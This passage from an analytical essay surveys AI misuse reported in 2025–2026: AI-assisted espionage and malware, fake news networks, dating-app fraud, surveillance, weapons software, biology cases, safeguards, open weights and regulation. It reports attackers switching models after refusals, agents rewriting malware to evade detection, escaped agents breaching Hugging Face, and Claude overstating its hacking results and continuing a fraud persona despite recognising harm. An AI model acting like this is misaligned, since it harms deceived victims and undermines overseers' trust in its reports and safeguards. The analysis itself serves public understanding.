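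Some outside experts were unconvinced. LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Other critics complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that security companies normally share to let others check their findings.

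LeCun's accusation about Anthropic's motives has no bearing on whether the attack happened. The complaint about evidence is fairer. Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work, 80 to 90 per cent, from the pace and volume of requests, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure responsibility, since the operators chose the victims and decided what to take. But the report also contains details that a company inventing a frightening story would probably have left out. Claude often exaggerated its results, listing passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its output.

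Tentler's doubt now looks weaker. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any malicious user directing them, so models can evidently carry out such attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several more campaigns, which people directed between December 2025 and August 2026.

In one case, a group of Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. Spies have always had to replace their malicious software once security companies learn to recognise it, which costs them time and money. This group had AI agents check whether security products detected its software and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. The group's members mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity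 records from a North African government agency, as well as the software for a drone's vision system. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, so part of the account has support from another company.

Anthropic cautions that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. It also says that autonomy is a poor measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

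### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study gives a better idea of what malicious users typically do than a few striking cases can. However, the researchers, who work for Anthropic, included only the banned accounts they knew enough about to classify using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

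| What the account's user did with a model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developed malicious software | 67% |
| Disguised files or information | 65% |
| Collected data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Moved between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most users wanted help with preparation. Only 54 used a model to move from machine to machine after breaking in, while GTG-1002 used Claude for most of that work. Its espionage campaign was therefore not typical of misuse at the time.

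Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the actor seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is making increasingly sophisticated attacks easier.

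The researchers add the score's components together, so someone who has built working malicious software can score fairly high without a known victim. Anthropic's own automated classifiers supplied part of the information, so AI systems helped to grade the misuse. The scoring also gives extra weight to activities such as moving through a network, which partly explains why the accounts rated riskiest did more of them.

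Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. In the first half of the year, Anthropic documented one serious account for every two minor ones. In the second half, 56 per cent of the accounts it documented were serious, or about two and a half for every two minor ones. If malicious users behaved the same way all year, Anthropic's investigators would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding and describing serious cases, relative to minor ones. That would be a big improvement for one year, but not an absurd one for a young team that was building new detection tools.

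The users' methods changed much less than their scores, which is another reason for caution. The typical account used a model for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Users shifted slightly from developing tools towards exploring victims' systems and extracting data. Some of the rise is probably real, but it doesn't show that malicious users became 1.7 times as dangerous within a year.

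### Whether attackers still need skill

The September 2026 report claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases are a good test of this claim because it describes who several of the attackers were.

| Attackers | Skill or backing they already had | What the models did for them |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Custom tools, and methods typical of a state service | Rebuilt tools, ran phishing, organised stolen data |
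| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Links to a group known for large data thefts | Made sense of unfamiliar systems and extracted data |
| A group in Changsha, China | At least two computing students, one of them a former intern at a security company | Searched for software flaws around the clock |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Unknown | Helped build tools and coordinated much of the work |

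Most of these people were hardly beginners. The activist is the best evidence for the claim that a chatbot can make up for skills its user lacks. In the spring of 2026 the activist, working alone, attacked 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media and think tanks and the companies that supply their software, and broke into at least 14. The activist combined the stolen records with tens of millions of others from earlier leaks and published a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement by name. This would once have taken a team. But the activist may already have been an expert, since Anthropic gives no information about their training.

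Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the study of banned accounts, had put the point more carefully in 2025. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes an interview in which he said that one person could now do what used to require a team, on the condition "If you're a sophisticated actor". That narrower claim fits the cases much better. An agent that works all night in ten places at once replaces labour, which greatly helps a skilled criminal who previously lacked accomplices.

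Some evidence also suggests that models replace skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that AI had written. The full report from that August describes North Korean workers who got remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences to earn money for the regime. They seemed unable to do basic programming or write professional messages without Claude, yet they passed as experts and kept their jobs. This is an odd form of misuse, since much of what they asked for was ordinary office work.

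Guru and colleagues also offer a statistical argument. Among the 832 accounts, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, which means that differences in skill account for about 8 per cent of the differences in the other components. So less skilled users could score nearly as high as experts. However, the study includes only people whose activity was serious enough to get them banned and clear enough to classify. Beginners who tried to attack someone and failed may be largely missing, and a fair test would have to include them.

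The claim is therefore about half right. Models have made it much easier for capable people to attack many victims, and have let some unskilled people write malware or pass for programmers. None of these cases establishes that a complete beginner can break into a well-defended network.

The CyberCartel case is similar. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports on research by Straiker, a cybersecurity start-up, that became public in October 2026. CyberCartel was an experienced gang that had targeted businesses in Latin America since at least 2012, and it used agents to do more of the same. With them it attacked more than 400 institutions, including banks and payment apps, faster than it could have by hand. It stole passwords and customer data and got into individual bank accounts with little human effort.

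The case is useful mainly because the evidence comes from outside the companies whose models the gang used. When one model refused a request, the gang tried another. The models included Claude, Grok (from Elon Musk's SpaceX) and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and none of the three companies could have seen the whole operation from its own records. But Straiker has a commercial interest in alarming people about AI attacks. The article's headline also suggests that the gang stole data from all 400 targets, while the text says only that it attacked them.

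### Fake newspapers and fake admirers

Influence campaigns can use language models to produce large amounts of text, as Bender and colleagues predicted in 2021. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran one of the nine campaigns in Anthropic's September report, and apparently promoted whatever politics its clients paid for. The agency set up about 70 fake news websites and more than 250 social media accounts to comment on them, and decided how to slant the coverage for each country. Claude wrote articles or rewrote real ones to match, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have responded to them.

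Anthropic rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. Claude supplied plenty of text for both the French network and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. The French network had no audience and reached two. The Russian operation had an audience and reached four, because a radio station broadcast its material every day. Investigators say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had funded the station, which had been on the air for years.

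Participants in the persuasion experiments had already agreed to a conversation, but real propagandists must first get someone's attention. An operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group did this by having Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts as a guide, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. The contacts apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. This is worrying because people are likely to trust an acquaintance more than a stranger's website. It is not known how many of the contacts, if any, changed their minds.

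Most campaigns reached few people. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic often finds campaigns while their operators are still preparing, and some might have reached more people later.

Fraud also depends on getting people's attention, which a Chinese app company did by building more than 20 dating apps. It told customers, many of them in the United States, that they were meeting real people, and they paid to keep the conversations going. About three quarters of the profiles belonged to characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged some 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 messages per person.

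The company also hired people for video calls and other tasks that Claude couldn't do, which made the other profiles more believable. Another AI model suggested what these workers should write. Anthropic does not report how much the customers spent.

Marcus's phrase "interactive fiction" describes this case well, except that the customers didn't know it was fiction. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, so Claude had little sign of the fraud within any one conversation. Yet in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning and stayed in character anyway. In some of these, the customer mentioned a serious illness or acute distress.

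### Surveillance and weapons

Hinton worried in 2023 about what a ruler might do with AI, and governments or people working for them appear often in the September report. In one of the most far-reaching cases, a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring the country's mobile phone networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards. The system was meant to collect calls and text messages and write a report on the owner of any number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the step that checked for one.

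Claude did the software engineering for the surveillance system, work that would otherwise have needed a team. The consultant decided what the system should do, and the service would choose whom to watch. By the time Anthropic banned the consultant, the service was running the system on its own computers with a different model, so the ban prevented further help from Claude but did not stop the surveillance.

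In Yemen, a group used Claude to write software for guiding rockets and missiles. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, identifies the group from the context as the Houthi militia, which Iran supports. The members already had the hardware, and they used separate copies of Claude to write, do research and check the work. They fired a guided rocket in a test that appears to have failed, then went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon. Claude probably saved these skilled people a good deal of time, but it did not make up for everything they lacked.

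### Biological research of unknown purpose

The September report also includes five biology cases. In one, from May 2026, researchers asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. The experiments would have made the virus better at spreading and at evading the immune system. The application described civilian research but placed it at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests. The researchers had reached Claude through a service that hid their location, whose operator returned within days of being banned. Claude later helped to edit papers on the same research, so the project had evidently gone beyond an application. There is no evidence that anyone made a weapon.

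Klein told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether anybody meant to turn the research into a weapon. Scientists make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory partly to learn which natural changes to watch for and how to design vaccines, but a person planning a weapon might do the same experiments and describe them in the same words. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries, and it does not claim that they intended harm.

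Misuse depends on intent, so nobody can say how many of these five cases, if any, were misuse. The filters obstructed medical research if the chikungunya researchers wanted a vaccine, but may have prevented serious harm if they wanted a weapon. Even the scientist's own account might not settle the question. Anthropic points out that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

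Andrew Weber, a former senior official at the American defence department who reviewed the report before publication, was more certain. He told Volz that the cases involved developers of state-sponsored biological weapons. He may have good reasons for thinking so, but the published facts don't establish it. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some could also have served a harmful purpose.

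WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who is uncomfortable with companies making such judgments for all of society without democratic oversight. A company that sees only a user's messages has little basis for judging a research programme. Government inspectors could visit the laboratory or ask who is funding the work, unless the country refuses to let them in.

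### Violence in police records

Police and court records link chatbots to a few acts of violence. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a rented Tesla truck, which exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas and injured seven people. Local police announced a week later that he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. A federal complaint says that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

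These records show that both men consulted a chatbot, but not that either needed one. Someone planning an attack in 2005 would have used a search engine, and investigators would have found the searches. Both attackers died, so no one can ask them what they would have done without a chatbot.

### What nobody has counted

Threat reports include only misuse that somebody noticed. Users who state their malicious aims openly are the easiest to catch, and Anthropic considers this a sign that they are not very sophisticated. The most careful users may therefore be missing from the reports, which would make the reports too reassuring. Anthropic also writes that it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so readers who took them as representative would be too alarmed. The company found no cyberattacks that used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, but that could mean that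 their safeguards worked or that the attackers hid better.

The number of banned accounts also doesn't match the number of people behind them. A propagandist in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news. One account in the biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some attackers stole the access keys of companies that were paying for Claude, so their activity appeared to come from those companies. Nobody can work out from such figures how common misuse is, or what share of malicious users the companies catch.

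A developer can't see what a criminal does with an open-weight model on his own computer. Anthropic learned about the local model in Mali only because the consultant had also used Claude. It learned in the same way that a Chinese researcher building software for attacking air defences had run a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Some malicious users, then, already combine the two kinds of model. Those who use only open-weight models could be rare, or they could outnumber everyone in the companies' reports.

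Other companies have described their cases in calmer terms. In October 2025, a month before Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 campaign, OpenAI wrote that malicious users were adding AI to their old methods to work faster and were not gaining new abilities from its models. In November, Google reported finding malicious programs that queried a language model while running, though some were still experimental. The companies may disagree less than they seem to, since Anthropic also says that the attacks in its September report relied on familiar methods and that AI has mainly changed how much they cost. A familiar method can still do far more damage when one person can use it on dozens of victims at once.

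Police figures don't show how much AI adds to fraud. Victims of all kinds of internet crime reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024, but scam victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages they received. The figures also leave out people whom AI helped to avoid a fraud. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. But OpenAI sells ChatGPT, and a single scammer can reach thousands of people, so the estimate doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the harm.

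The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without AI. ShinyHunters and CyberCartel were stealing data before they had AI agents, and some of the victims in these reports would have lost data anyway. Anthropic cites break-ins that took only two or three hours as evidence of AI's effect, but it does not report how long the same groups took, or how many victims they had in a typical month, before they began using Claude.

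## Whether misuse can be prevented

After Anthropic banned the consultant who was building Mali's surveillance system, the intelligence service continued its work with another model. Such cases support Hinton's remark that it was "hard to see" how anyone could keep bad actors from using AI for bad things. He was surely right if he meant all bad actors, but nobody can keep all of them from misusing cars or telephones either. A safeguard can still be worth having if it stops many malicious users, or delays them while their targets prepare, and leaves the system useful to everyone else.

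### What a company can do with its own model

A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests using the same kind of ratings that teach it to be helpful. But the model has only the conversation to go on, so a toxicologist who asks about a fatal dose may get the same refusal as a poisoner.

Filters are separate models that read the request and the answer and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Because malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter can stop mostly harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter stops 95 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 malicious ones and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it stops are harmless. A company therefore has good reason to keep its strictest filters for subjects where missing a malicious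 request could be disastrous. Anthropic uses such filters against chemical and biological weapons, and exempts some users after vetting them by hand.

Monitoring everything an account does over days or weeks can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. But it often works only after some harm has occurred, and customers may dislike a company examining their conversations. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return, and let a company give a known biologist an answer that it would refuse a stranger. But they also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist living under a hostile government.

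Malicious users sometimes evade all of these safeguards. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes a study of 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026, which found that skilled members were turning to open-weight models that no company supervises.

Safeguards can nonetheless improve a good deal. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its models' safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests about hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten against Astra would still have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Companies therefore need to monitor attempts as well as refuse them, because a company that notices the first few can close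 the account before the tenth.

### Danger thresholds and restricted access

Companies reserve their strictest measures for models that pass a danger threshold, a level of ability they define in advance. OpenAI calls its highest level for hacking "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

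In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released Astra anyway. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers received the most advanced features. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the American government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. Anthropic similarly sells Fable to the public but reserves Mythos for selected organisations.

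Splitting access in this way gives dangerous abilities to people who have a reason to use them well. But a hospital's only computer technician gets the weaker version, and Axios adds that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for an attack. OpenAI declined to name the organisations it had chosen. Fortune notes that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company hopes to sell to the organisations it chooses to trust.

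Anthropic distinguishes two levels of risk from chemical and biological weapons. The lower level covers help that would let individuals or small groups with few resources obtain known kinds of weapons. The higher level covers help for better-resourced teams, perhaps with expert members, to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the protections meant for the lower level, including filters and measures against theft of the model's weights. It judged that the model had not reached the higher level, and called that risk low "but with substantial uncertainty".

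Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a product is safe enough just because it is ready to sell. But OpenAI and Anthropic each write their own thresholds, run the tests and judge the results. The thresholds also mostly describe what a model can do, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that this can differ greatly from what a person achieves with the model.

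### How long a limit on access lasts

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company cannot withdraw them as it could withdraw a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access, which the developer gives up permanently on release. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains in the weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it.

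AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

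Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. It is less clear that the gap in hacking ability is still closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, although Epoch and AISI use different tests.

If a lag of 4 to 7 months holds for Astra, an open-weight model should match its hacking abilities between January and April 2027. It might take longer, because closed models improved unusually fast in April 2026 and AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Developers of open-weight models may also decide not to release a dangerous one.

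Limiting access therefore gives defenders a few months, and the benefit depends on how they use them. Suppose a trusted tester finds a flaw in hospital software on its first day of access. The maker needs a month to repair the flaw, and a slow hospital needs five more to install the repair. The hospital is protected a month early if attackers take seven months to catch up, but exposed for two months if they take only four. If the tester never examines that software, the delay doesn't help the hospital.

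Cost will not deter attackers much once an open-weight model is capable enough. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek was also less capable.

### The case for open weights

Open-weight models have advantages for honest users. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone else, and no provider can change or withdraw it. AISI points out that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights.

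Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. In an emergency, a defender needs a model that won't block her requests because they look like an attacker's. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face's success doesn't answer this objection, because the company has engineers who could put a new model to work quickly.

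The argument about power is harder to answer. If the best models are all closed, a few American companies decide who may use them to defend themselves. Anyone who shares Whittaker's worries about corporate control has a reason to want open weights, even if they somewhat increase misuse. But open weights are only a partial remedy, because training a leading model still takes a large company.

The balance between these considerations may depend on the subject. In hacking, the same model can help both attackers and defenders, but nothing the victims could do with the model at home would offset a novice's gain in making a biological virus. A developer could try leaving dangerous biology out of the training text and releasing a model trained on the rest, and most users would lose little. AISI thinks that combining several such methods could reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

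### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected software makers and other organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix software flaws before similar models became common. This is the most sensible use of that lead time. Mythos Preview was one of the two models behind the jumps in hacking ability that AISI observed that month.

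Repairing software flaws before attackers can exploit them depends on finding nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders repair 80. If attackers then find ten of the original 100 at random, the chance that at least one is still unrepaired is about 90 per cent. If defenders had repaired 99, it would be 10 per cent. Real searches are not random, which favours defenders because similar models tend to find the same flaws.

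Repairs also have to reach users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, so until people install it, it may help attackers more than defenders. AI makes this old problem worse by shortening the time an attacker needs, and a project that finds thousands of flaws will also publish many repairs that attackers can study.

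Defenders should gain more from AI than attackers when they can search for software flaws first and one repair reaches every user quickly, as with a phone that updates itself overnight. They gain less with hospital equipment that staff are afraid to restart, or a factory controller whose maker has gone out of business. There is no equivalent repair for phishing, because people will keep trusting messages that seem to come from their bank.

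The better defence against fraud is to check payments. A bank can hold an unusual transfer and phone the customer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the message that prompted it. These checks also delay customers who have a good reason for an unusual payment, such as someone buying a house that day.

Screening DNA orders works in much the same way. A company that makes synthetic DNA compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This hinders anyone who needs to order material, however they learned what to order. Some honest researchers have to wait while the company examines a harmless order that resembles a dangerous one. A customer who is refused can try a less careful supplier, so screening needs a rule that covers all suppliers. Screening matters more than its counterpart in software, because vulnerabilities in the human body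 can't be fixed as quickly as those in software.

### What governments require in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Makers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test for failures by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents promptly (Libnanews, *AI*).

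A European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work well against a chatbot, but it could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. Unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say it plans formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not until January. The Commission confirms only the requests. No malicious user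 directed those agents, so the proceedings may reveal little about how the EU would treat a company whose customer misused its model.

A newer EU rule, in force since 2 December, bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover (*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, The Brussels Times, 2026). On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. Targeting the apps is promising even where the underlying model is open-weight, because most of their users could not set up a model themselves and have to find an app somewhere.

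In the United States, the main new laws come from the states. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or in some cases 24. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

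New York's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same developer $600 million.

The federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single-page document according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They agreed to monitor their models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board check the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although a federal task force is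 considering whether existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies in the accord agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether they meet these deadlines. Since June, the government has also run a voluntary review of some closed models before release, but The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open-source models.

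| Measure | Legal force | Who checks the company | Permission needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding | European Commission | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | State office | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Independent auditor | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor hired by the company | No |
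| Hinton's proposal | None so far | Regulator | Yes |

### Approval on the model of medicines

Hinton thinks companies should have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must convince America's Food and Drug Administration. In Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he says this takes a drug company about $1 billion worth of work and is "the very least we should have for AI". Ma reports that the comparison appealed to members of Congress at a closed briefing in September. By November, according to Libnanews, Hinton was proposing an international authority that would weigh a model's expected benefits against its possible harms.

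Marcus had already recommended licensing on the FDA's model at a Senate hearing in May 2023, though Entrepreneur calls the idea new. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported licensing at the hearing. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objected that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to reach patients, and that people die waiting for it. It also reported Marcus's own worry that a few large companies might capture the regulator and use costly rules to keep out smaller rivals.

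An analyst in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* adds that a model is out of date within about six months, so one that spent years in testing would be obsolete before its release. He would rather make companies liable for harm and require them to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine the models.

The objection about time is a strong argument against copying the FDA's procedure but a weaker one against the principle, since a regulator could be required to decide within weeks. Insurance might work well for fraud or data theft but would work badly for a pandemic, because the damage would exceed anything an insurer could pay.

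A better objection to the comparison with drug trials is that malicious users look for ways around a model's safeguards and share what they find. A drug that was safe for thousands of patients will probably be safe for the next thousand, but a model could pass its tests in March and be unsafe by June even if nobody had changed it. Regulators would have to keep reviewing models after release and be able to withdraw them, as they do with drugs.

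Prescription rules are the part of drug regulation most applicable to AI misuse. Regulators allow some dangerous drugs but control who can obtain them, much as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking features. But with drugs, a public authority sets the conditions and has to defend them. A similar system for AI would address the complaint about a private list of unnamed testers.

Prescriptions work partly because a patient cannot copy a pill. People can copy and modify an open-weight model, so a regulator would have to judge before release everything they might later turn it into. An American regulator would also have no say over weights that a company published abroad. Hinton's move from the idea of a federal regulator to an international one therefore makes sense, but an international regulator would need the agreement of China, whose companies made both open-weight models in AISI's comparison.

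## How the near-term concern compares with arguments about catastrophe

Any regulator would have a limited staff and would have to choose which dangers to study first. Some critics think governments have already chosen badly, because warnings of extinction have drawn attention away from people AI is hurting now. These critics assume that present harms and catastrophes are separate problems, but several researchers deny this.

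### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Hinton's interviews annoyed people who had spent years documenting the harms of AI already in use. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered him within about two weeks. They wrote that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people and the planet that the technology affects today. Their examples of current harm included the water used to cool data centres, an estimated 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized one.

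The journal *Nature* took the same side in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main arguments in the editorial. One is that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages a race between countries, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what to do about AI.

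The strongest form of the complaint that catastrophe arguments distract from near-term harms is that legislators have limited time. If a parliamentary committee spends the spring hearing about superhuman machines, a bill on biased hiring software may wait another year. That delay benefits the company that sells the software, even if every witness was sincere and extinction is possible.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the editors overlooked a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they treat chest pain as a possible heart attack, even though many cases are harmless, because missing a real one is so much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because they consider a wrongful conviction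 worse than a wrongful acquittal. Price argues that with extinction, the burden falls on those who want to set the danger aside. Leading scientists in the field had raised the concern, and he did not believe a journal's editors could have assembled the expertise to dismiss it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management claimed to be aiming for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that the risk from AI should be no higher than that of commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. It is unclear what would count as a flight for AI, though. If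 each new model counts as one, nobody could show that any model met the standard.

Price's rule is a good reason to study a small chance of extinction, but Nature's editors could accept it and still object that the study takes people and money needed to address present harms. Price grants that both are limited, and recommends that the same community work on both kinds of risk to avoid wasteful specialisation. This will help where the work overlaps, but an expert on hiring software won't learn to control a runaway agent just by working near someone who can.

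Swoboda and colleagues examine the complaint itself. On their reconstruction, it holds that talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it,
- technology executives dominate discussions of policy and ask to regulate themselves,
- companies steer public debate towards future risks,
- politicians legislate for future systems.

For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of doom do. Executives in other industries were influential too, usually by playing dangers down, as tobacco companies did. They also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and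 vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

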